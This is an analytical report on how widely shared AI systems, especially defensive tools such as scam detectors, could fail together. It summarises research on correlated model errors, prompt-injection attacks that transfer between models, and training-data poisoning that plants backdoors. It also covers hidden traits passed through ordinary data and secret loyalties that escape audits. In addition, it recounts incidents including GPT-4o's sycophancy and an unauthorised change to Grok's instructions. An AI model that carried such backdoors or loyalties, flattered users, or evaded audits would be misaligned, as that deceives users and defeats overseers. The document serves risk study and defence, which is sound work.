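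Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently detailed account of questions and abilities can explain away any pattern of agreement. More statistics won't solve this problem unless someone first decides which causes of agreement to treat as harmless. For Helm, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to detect their dependence. But the Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at, so the researchers concluded that some of the similarity was real.

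Goel and colleagues had thought difficulty was not a major factor, because models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. The two findings are compatible because Goel and colleagues were explaining why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were asking how similar models are in the first place.

Knight and Leveson wrote of software that "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The same is true for the victims of a scam that several detectors miss, but the reason matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more providers. If a cloned voice is so good that no detector could catch it, adding detectors is a waste of money. If it fools only detectors trained on similar recordings, one trained on different recordings might catch it. Researchers could find out which is the case by giving the missed messages to trained people, or to detectors built in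 a very different way.

### What models pick out of a text

Models may also select similar information as important. This matters for defensive AI that summarises documents or highlights misleading passages, because users may never look at what it leaves out.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared models with people who had highlighted web pages for their own purposes, using 2,523 sets of highlights from 120 documents. They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank the sentences in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth. Two readers may overlap just because both favour sentences near the beginning, so the researchers subtracted the overlap they would expect from sentence position and length.

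The remainder was 4.0% of the selected sentences for two readers and 9.3% for the median pair of models. Of the 153 pairs of models, 99 were clearly more alike than two readers. When selecting 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document, two readers chose about four of the same sentences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, chose about nine of the same sentences, but they were more alike than most pairs.

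Excess agreement between models rose from 0.056 for pairs from 2024 to 0.178 for pairs from 2026, although the smallest models were no more alike than people. Models' agreement with readers also rose, from 0.013 to 0.037, but even the best models agreed with readers no more than readers agreed with one another.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers:

- The 2026 models were also larger on average and mostly closed, so the rise may have more to do with size than with date. Four later OpenAI models showed no steady increase in agreement, though only a few months separated them.
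- The researchers used each model's top choices but a random selection from the highlights of people who had marked more than a fifth of the text. When they selected at random from GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 5's choices in the same way, the gap between models and readers halved, from 0.163 to 0.082.
- All the models had the same instructions, and the readers had none. When the researchers asked a model to predict what readers would highlight instead of ranking sentences by importance, it retained only 39% of its usual agreement with itself.

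The difference in instructions would exist outside the study too, because millions of people ask chatbots to summarise things in much the same words. But there is no correct list of important sentences, so the study measures shared choices rather than shared errors. Shared choices could still be dangerous, because if most models leave out the same kind of sentence, a dishonest company could put the worst term of a contract in a sentence of that kind.

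### Errors in forecasts

The strongest figure for error correlation comes from the first of three forecasting studies in Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a website where people forecast things like elections and new technology. The outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised it to 0.78.

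A standard formula converts this into a number of independent forecasters. If *n* forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and every two errors have correlation *r*, then the average of the forecasts is as good as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For three models with *r* = 0.77, this comes to 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Spiro's paper gives approximately 1.3, which is what the formula gives for an unlimited number of models.

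| Error correlation | 3 models count as | 10 models count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

These numbers suggest that asking three chatbots is hardly better than asking one, although part of the 0.77 follows automatically from how Spiro defined an error. Each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. A surprising outcome therefore moves all the errors in the same direction, even if the forecasts have nothing in common.

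This effect can be very large. Suppose two people forecast events by picking random numbers between 0 and 1, and half of the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated. But the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random numbers a variance of about 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75. That is almost the same as the correlation between the three models' errors.

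Spiro's other figures allow a rough correction for bad luck that no forecaster could have avoided. Leaving aside their general tendency to overestimate the chance of "yes", the models had an average squared error of about 0.16. With a correlation of 0.77, any two models share about 0.125 of that. The Metaculus community's forecasts had a squared error of 0.084. If all of that was bad luck, subtracting it from both numbers leaves a shared error of about 0.04 out of a total of about 0.08. The correlation would then be about 0.5, and three models would count as 1.5 independent ones.

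The true figure could be higher or lower. Some of the community's error came from its own mistakes, so subtracting all of it removes too much. But people on Metaculus could follow the news while a question was open and the models could not, so any surprise that the news would have prevented still counts as a shared error here.

The original figure of 1.2 still roughly shows how little accuracy people would gain by averaging the three models, because averaging removes neither shared faults nor bad luck, but it is a poor measure of how many faults the models share. Spiro compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, but a fair comparison would calculate people's errors on the same questions and in the same way. The figure also doesn't apply to scam detection, where a message is already genuine or fraudulent when the detector sees it.

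In a second study, Spiro tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards those the models would later give, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the truth as more information came in. Once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' forecasts was small (a coefficient of 0.023) and could easily have been due to chance.

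This null result is weak evidence that people are unaffected. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size it observed, and Spiro estimates that about 500 questions would be needed. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, whose best squared error was 0.161, so they had little reason to copy them. People who ask a chatbot about a suspicious email may be more willing to defer to it.

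The third study compared the biases of people and models across five subjects, including technology and health. Before ChatGPT, people tended to be overoptimistic about the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data, which would mean they were more likely to reinforce people's errors than to introduce new ones.

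The evidence for this is weak. With only five subjects, even the correlation of 0.87 narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and chance could easily explain the change after ChatGPT. Spiro's definition of errors is also a problem. About three quarters of the questions came from before ChatGPT, so the models' overall biases depended heavily on the same outcomes as the people's earlier biases. If few predicted technologies happened to arrive in those years, both groups would look overoptimistic about technology. The later questions had less influence on the models' overall figures, so the resemblance could have weakened even if nobody had changed how they made forecasts.

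### Why models err alike

The most obvious cause is overlapping training data. Large language models all learn from much of the public internet, so a false claim repeated on thousands of websites is likely to reach all of them. In experiments for *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that sharing training data made systems' outcomes more uniform. The effect of sharing a foundation model, their term for a base model that others adapt, was "more complicated". Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* gives the picture collection ImageNet and the model GPT-4 as examples of components that many systems share.

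Similar training after this stage may add to the effect. Developers teach their models to follow instructions and reward them for answers that people rate highly. If raters at different companies prefer the same confident tone, the models may all learn to sound sure when they should express doubt. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also found signs that using a different type of network might not be enough to diversify errors.

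Having developers in different countries may not help much either. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, pairs of models from different countries agreed slightly more than pairs from the same country (0.095 against 0.090). A government that supported a national chatbot to avoid dependence on foreign companies might control its updates but still find that it had much the same blind spots as foreign models.

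Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a more direct cause of shared errors. It is often cheaper than collecting expert answers from people, but the new model learns some of the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills. Suppose six out of ten scam detectors learned from the same model's verdicts, and that model always treated messages from hacked charity accounts as genuine. All six might do the same, even though they came from different companies. Distillation would also help small providers compete, so the number of providers could grow while the number of independent judgements stayed the same.

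Outsiders often can't tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The models may have an unannounced connection, or the leaderboard's records may contain an error. If the records are right, a customer who bought both models to get a second opinion would almost never have seen them disagree on a question that both got wrong.

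Some of the similarity between models' errors may be a side effect of progress. Weak models make many careless errors, often on different questions from one another. As models improve, they stop making these errors, and those that remain are mostly on questions that are hard for all of them. Their errors then become more alike, even though the models fail together less often. For example, if two models each miss 10% of scams with an error correlation of 0.2, both miss the same scam 2.8% of the time. If two better models each miss only 1% but have an error correlation of 0.5, this happens about 0.5% of the time.

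These causes are hard to separate. Spiro suggests that the forecasting models' shared errors come from overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar network designs, but doesn't try to work out which matters most.

### Shared errors in detecting manipulation

These studies used exam questions, job applications, forecasts and highlighted sentences. None measured how often defensive AIs from different providers miss the same manipulative messages. Earlier comparisons of Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers are closer to the subject, but they show how often the two chatbots agree, not how often both are wrong about the same claim.

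Multiple-choice exams leave out much of what a defensive AI does. A chatbot may search the web before judging a news story, for example. Chatbots' errors could then be more alike than on exams if several of them find the same false article, or less alike if they have access to different sources. Goel and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure similarity in free-text answers, the form in which most people get advice from a chatbot.

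Researchers could test whether two scam detectors make the same errors by sending both 10,000 known scam messages and counting the ones that get past both. If each detector missed 1% and their errors were independent, the researchers would expect one message to get past both. With an error correlation of 0.1, they would expect about 11. Independent detectors would be very unlikely to miss 11 of the same messages, so even this weak correlation would be easy to spot.

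Estimating the chance that ten detectors all fail together would be much harder, because correlations between pairs don't determine it. In the earlier example of a gap common to ten detectors, about one message in 1,000 got past all ten. If there were no common gap and messages varied in difficulty along a smooth curve (a beta distribution), only about one in 4 million would get past all ten, even with the same miss rate and the same correlation between pairs.

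Researchers would therefore need to look directly for gaps that the detectors share, and a random sample of old scams might not reveal any. Fraudsters can test a message on several detectors and send only a version that gets past them all, so the messages that matter most may not have been written yet.

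## Can one flaw be used against everyone?

Most studies of shared errors use questions that weren't designed to cause failures. A fraudster or a hostile state looks for failures on purpose and may try thousands of messages until one gets through. The system's average error rate then matters less than how hard it is to find an error, because an attacker who finds one can use it against every user.

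### What a flaw is worth to an attacker

Suppose 10 million people use defensive AI, finding a flaw costs $1 million, and each person fooled is worth $1 to the attacker. If everyone uses one system, the attacker takes in $10 million. If people divide equally among ten systems with unrelated flaws, one flaw reaches only a million people, and the attacker just covers the cost of finding it. But if the flaw has a 50% chance of working on each of the other nine systems, it works on an average of 4.5 of them, and the attacker can expect to take in $5.5 million.

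| Arrangement | Expected gain | Gain minus search cost |
|---|---|---|
| One system | $10 million | $9 million |
| Ten systems, unrelated flaws | $1 million | $0 |
| Ten systems, 50% chance of transfer to each other system | $5.5 million | $4.5 million |

With *n* equal systems and a probability *t* of transfer to each of the others, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

10 × (1 + (*n* − 1)*t*) / *n*

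As the number of systems grows, this approaches 10*t*. If half of all flaws transfer, the attacker can expect more than $5 million however many providers there are. With twenty providers, the attack would be unprofitable only if the transfer rate were below about 5%. If the rate were above 10%, the attack would be profitable with any number of providers.

The result also depends on how much it costs to find a flaw. Even if everyone used the same system, its provider could deter the attacker by making flaws ten times as expensive to find. But if a flaw costs only $100,000 to find, an attacker can find a separate one for each of ten systems and still make $9 million. These calculations also assume that the attacker wants a profit, and a state that wants to swing an election may be willing to lose money.

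### How often attacks transfer

The best recent evidence on transfer comes from a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models by hiding instructions in the emails, files and web pages the models had to read (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, a successful attack also had to leave no sign in the model's reply to its user. Participants hijacked every model, but their success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is about 200 attempts per success against the strongest model and 12 against the weakest, so a good provider can make an attacker's search much longer.

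The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models.

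In the cost example, transfer rates of 44% to 81% would give the attacker between $5 million and $8.3 million. This weakens the case for having many providers. If most of the extra providers are weaker than the market leader, their users are exposed both to cheap attacks on weak models and to many of the expensive attacks developed against the leader.

These transfer rates may be too high, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model before trying it on another. They could also see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. The competition tested assistants that carry out tasks, not scam detectors, so it shows that rival companies' models share weaknesses, but not how often one scam would get past all of them.

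Some other attacks transfer less well. *ThinkTrap* (2025) tested prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers, which ties up the provider's computers. Prompts developed against one model had limited success even on other models in the same family, but worked well on models fine-tuned on the same data (the examples used to adapt a base model). A buyer who wants two detectors with different flaws may therefore learn more by asking about their training data than by comparing brands.

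Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. Their program looks for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. For eight models from five providers, it needed 5.4 attacks on average. That number fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of six models, it fell from 3.3 to 1.7.

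If each attack cost $1 million, the shared training would have cut the cost of breaking all eight models from $5.4 million to $3.8 million. Some of that drop may have come from individual models getting weaker. But in a separate test on ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's answers reduced the group's resistance by 15% and the average model's by only 5%, which suggests that the models also came to share more flaws. The attacks made models answer harmful requests, and the program had access to the models' internals, which a fraudster attacking a closed chatbot would not have.

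### Poisoned training data

Attackers can also plant a flaw instead of searching for one. For example, they can poison a model's training data with doctored documents that teach it a backdoor. Researchers used to assume an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that planting a backdoor in a large model took about as many poisoned documents as planting one in a small model. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, although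 the largest models had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a detector pass certain scams might take more documents to plant. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that one type of backdoor survived post-training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and that the attack worked better on larger models. But poison made up 0.1% of the data in that experiment, hundreds of times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. On prompts without the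 trigger, the poisoned models produced the planted output at most 0.06% of the time, so ordinary users would hardly ever see it.

Using more providers would give little protection against poison on the public web, because the big developers all collect much of the same text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia. The same few hundred documents could therefore plant one backdoor in several companies' models, though some companies might filter the documents out or collect the pages at a different time. Using more providers would help more against poison in the private data that each company buys from its own contractors.

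### Traits hidden in ordinary data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than it did before training. If the teacher favoured a government instead of an animal, the student might become a biased defensive AI, and nobody who read the training data would see why.

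Scientific American reported that in Cloud and colleagues' study, a teacher model's traits passed to a student model only if the two were very similar, such as two versions of the same base model. Training on numbers the teacher generated changes the student's weights so that it imitates the teacher. If both models started from the same weights, that change also tends to bring over the teacher's other traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction.

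Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared base model isn't necessary, although it makes a big difference. They ran many versions of the number experiment on small models, and a student passed their test if it named the target animal more readily than any untreated student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed, and the median rise in their preference was 35 percentage points. When the two had different architectures, 14% passed, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

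The condition was weaker when the student learned instead from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. A preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But this signal was less well hidden, because the probabilities included those for animal names, and transfer fell sharply when the researchers left these out.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that changing the instructions at the start of a conversation often removed it. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect by adjusting all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

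Ordinary text seems to carry hidden preferences between companies' models much better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 answer everyday requests briefly while secretly favouring a target such as Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that seemed to hint at the target and used the rest to train other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When asked about its favourites, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 64% of the time, even with a random tenth of the training data removed. The figure was still 44% when another model had first paraphrased every answer.

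This effect depended on the percentage of poisoned data, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents. The main experiments used only poisoned answers, so a provider that mixed in plenty of data from other sources would get some protection.

Having more providers would therefore help if they built their own base models and didn't train them on one another's answers. It would help much less if they all adapted the same open-weight model, because hidden traits pass most easily between versions of one model. One compromised detector could then affect any others that learned from its verdicts.

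### Insiders, owners and governments

Someone who controls a model's training doesn't need to hide anything on the web. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* says a model has a "secret loyalty" if somebody has deliberately made it serve a particular person, company or state without telling its users. The model could act on that loyalty only when given a password, or look for opportunities to do so in every conversation. *Secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of a model that adds subtle bugs to the code it writes when it detects that it is working for the US government.

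The owner of a defensive AI may be in the best position to use one flaw against everyone who relies on it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that a chief executive could use advanced AI to give models loyalties that nobody else could detect, and that the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of its competitors. A precedent outside AI is Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. In a milder case, users found in July 2025 that Grok 4 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, who founded its developer, xAI, before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended.

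Diversity gives the most protection against this kind of attack, because an insider at one company has no access to another company's models. To reach most users of ten equally popular systems, a conspirator would need insiders at six companies. If each recruit had a 20% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with one insider would stay secret 80% of the time and a plot with six only 26%.

As with political pressure, diversity helps against a government only if some providers are outside its reach. An attacker can also compromise providers through a shared supplier. The research agenda cites work in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens text for dangerous content, while weakening it so little that testers could miss the change. If ten providers bought their classifier from the same company, one insider there could compromise all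 ten. The agenda recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get the tools for testing it from someone else.

### How well auditors find planted behaviour

The number of people who share a system matters more because auditors can't yet reliably find backdoors before release. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models of three sizes to serve one politician. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. They did so in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that didn't.

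The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty through conversation alone, as outside auditors of a closed chatbot have to. Five techniques revealed nothing, even when the questions drew on knowledge of what triggered the behaviour. When the questions drew on the politician's identity, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts and most did worse.

Checking the training data worked better. A Claude model picked out poisoned conversations from samples of the data, though less precisely when they were rarer. But those conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were easy to recognise. Draganov and colleagues told a filter exactly how their attack worked and what its target was, but it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers, about as many as a filter might flag in clean data. Questioning the finished models revealed a problem in those that always favoured the target, but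 worked much less well on those that did so only after a trigger.

Auditors who can see inside a model have better tools. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, such as any question about a certain election.

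*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which looks for phrases similar to the trigger. For a model that misbehaved after a special form of the word "deployment", the top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would help an auditor narrow the search. In controlled tests, researchers have also used a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. A provider could run such a check on every answer, though a careful attacker might train the model to evade it.

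Skilled attackers would probably be harder to catch than these test results suggest, because they can plant hidden behaviour by whichever method auditors are worst at detecting. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and found that auditors' success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Models that had learned it from example conversations were harder to audit than models that had learned it from documents, and extra training against confessing made detection harder still.

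Outsiders can scan for backdoors in a model with public weights, such as Meta's scam detector, but only the provider can look inside a closed chatbot. An insider who planted a backdoor at the provider might also be in charge of looking for it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that real security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain.

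### Repairing a flaw for everyone at once

A central provider can fix a known flaw for everyone with one update, which is a good defence against ordinary fraud. For example, an attacker might pay $1 million for a flaw that lets them take $1 each from 1% of a system's users every day. If 10 million people all use one system, the attacker takes $100,000 a day. If the provider fixes the flaw after five days, the attacker has taken only $500,000 and lost money overall.

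Ten providers might do worse if a flaw in one also affects half of the others. If the first provider fixes it in five days and the others take 50, the attacker makes about $2.3 million, compared with $50,000 if the providers' flaws were unrelated. The providers could prevent the larger gain by warning one another quickly.

Dziemian and colleagues' results give some reason to think that providers can close known gaps. On the same collection of attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 45% of the time and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 16% of the time. This is partly because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was also a new model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly a provider can repair a model already in use. The researchers gave developers the attacks that had succeeded against their models, which should make such repairs easier.

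Fixing a flaw doesn't help when an attacker needs to use it only once. If a false story gets past everyone's defensive AI on the night before an election, the provider can fix the flaw the next morning, but people will already be voting. A backdoor suits this kind of attack especially well because there are no victims to report it until someone uses the trigger.

An attacker who saves a flaw for a particular day risks losing it to a routine update. If each monthly update has a 10% chance of removing the flaw by accident, the flaw has a 28% chance of still working after a year. If everyone uses one system, that is also the attacker's chance of reaching everyone. With ten systems, an attacker who buys a separate flaw in each spends $10 million instead of $1 million, and has only about a 3.6% chance that six or more still work. The advantage of having ten systems shrinks if the flaws share a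 cause that the updates leave in place, such as the same poisoned web pages.

A single provider could get similar protection by changing its model more often. If it updated the model weekly and each update had the same 10% chance of removing the flaw, the flaw would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a year. But this would not stop an insider, who could add a backdoor to the last update before the vote.

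## Would a shared failure be noticed and repaired?

A provider can repair a flaw for everyone with one update, but only after someone has noticed it. Past failures of widely shared systems give some idea of how long noticing takes. Three affected automated defences: Google's warnings about dangerous websites, the security software that CrowdStrike runs on its customers' computers, and the bot detector at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. In five more recent cases, the problem was in the answers of a chatbot or AI summary. The last case is Crypto AG, a cipher-machine maker secretly owned by two intelligence services.

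| Case | Cause | Reach | Time to notice | Time to repair | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google warnings, 2009 | Stray "/" in a blacklist | Nearly all search results | Minutes | About 40 minutes per user | Users and Google staff |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Defective update | Millions of computers | At most 78 minutes | Ten days for about 99% of machines | Customers whose computers crashed |
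| Cloudflare, 2025 | Oversized data file | Thousands of websites | 3 minutes | 3 hours for most traffic | An automated test |
| GPT-4o flattery, 2025 | Training on users' approval | ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users | About 3 days | About 5 days | Users and OpenAI staff |
| Grok's instructions, 2025 | Unauthorised change | Unknown | Hours | Hours | Users of X |
| ChatGPT's "goblins", 2025–26 | Reward for a playful style | Unknown | Unknown | Over four months | Users and OpenAI staff |
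| Google health summaries, 2026 | Missing medical context | Unknown | Unknown | Days, and only in part | The Guardian |
| America.gov, 2026 | Unclear | Unknown | About a day | None reported | Journalists |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | Deliberately weakened ciphers | Over 120 countries | Hints from the 1970s, full story in 2020 | Never | Journalists |

### Failures that nobody could miss

Google labels search results "This site may harm your computer" when they lead to sites on a blacklist. *Google confesses to human error* (Martin, 2009) reports that someone updating the list by hand on 31 January 2009 added a lone "/". Every web address contains a slash, so the warning appeared beside every result. The Los Angeles Times' *Google mistakenly warns that search results ‘may harm your computer’* (2009) reports that the fault occurred between 6:30 and 7:25 a.m. California time. MediaPost's *This Google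 May Harm Your Computer* adds that five of that day's top 25 trending searches on Google were about the fault. Users could recognize the error without a second opinion because they knew that the whole web couldn't be dangerous.

CrowdStrike's failure was just as obvious but took much longer to repair. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file meant to help its software spot new kinds of attack. The file was defective, but a bug in the program that checked such files let it through, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed, as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled millions of computers, according to The Hacker News (2024), and withdrawing it did not fix machines that had already crashed. Television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments, The Independent's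 *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines to come back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, but did not do this for these smaller files. It has since promised to stage them too. If a bad file goes to 1% of customers first and their machines crash, the other 99% are safe. Staging would help much less with a blind spot in a scam detector, because nothing unusual would happen to the first 1%.

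Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is the most instructive of the three, because one fault had some effects that were obvious and others that were easy to miss. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that a database change had filled one of its bot detector's files with duplicate entries, pushing it past a limit of 200. This crashed the newer version of the company's software, and CyberInsider (2025) reports that visitors to thousands of sites got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, as if they were all bots. Sites that blocked bots therefore shut out real people, who could complain. If the fault had given everyone a high score instead, bots would have got in and no visitor would have had a reason to complain. Cloudflare's email filter also became less accurate at catching spam during the outage, though the company says this had no critical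 effect on customers.

An automated test detected the errors within three minutes, and ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also saw them within minutes. But finding the cause took nearly three hours. Cloudflare's system made a new copy of the file every five minutes, and some copies were good, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which was hosted outside its network, went down by coincidence.

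### Bad answers that looked normal

Chatbot failures are rarely so obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

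OpenAI compared the new version with the old one before release. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, and it did well on the company's standard tests, but none of those tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them. It finished the release on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and started to restore the old version on Monday. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting outright delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A model with milder flattery might have stayed in use for months, since most people who enjoy an answer don't report it.

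OpenAI has since described a way to look for failures that nobody predicted (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). AI judges read old conversations in which the user's mood got worse and look for something ChatGPT did wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations, and the judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed. But a search that starts from worsening mood will tend to miss a false answer that leaves the user content.

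The change to Grok's instructions on 14 May 2025 came to light quickly because it affected unrelated conversations. Someone at xAI had directed the chatbot to give a particular response on a political topic, and for several hours it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, users would have had much less reason to suspect it. xAI admitted that its review process had failed to stop the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company had blamed another unauthorised change in February, The Decoder (2025) reports. It now publishes Grok's instructions so that outsiders can check them, according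 to IT-Online. Publishing them would expose another edit of the same kind, but not a bias trained into the model.

A harmless oddity gives a better idea of how long a subtle bias can last. From November 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% after one model launched. The company didn't find the cause until after it had launched another model the following March. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to ordinary answers, probably in part because OpenAI trains models on earlier models' output. By the time the company found the cause, it had already started to train GPT-5.5, which had the habit too.

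A slight bias in how a chatbot describes its provider's critics could spread from one model to the next in the same way as overuse of the word "goblin", but it would be harder to detect because there is no particular word to search for.

A case from 2026 suggests that noticing an error doesn't guarantee a full repair. In January, The Guardian found that Google's AI summaries gave "normal" ranges for liver tests that could falsely reassure patients, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Patients who are falsely reassured have no reason to complain until their illness gets worse. Google removed the summaries for two searches (Gizmodo, 2026), but slightly reworded searches could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026).

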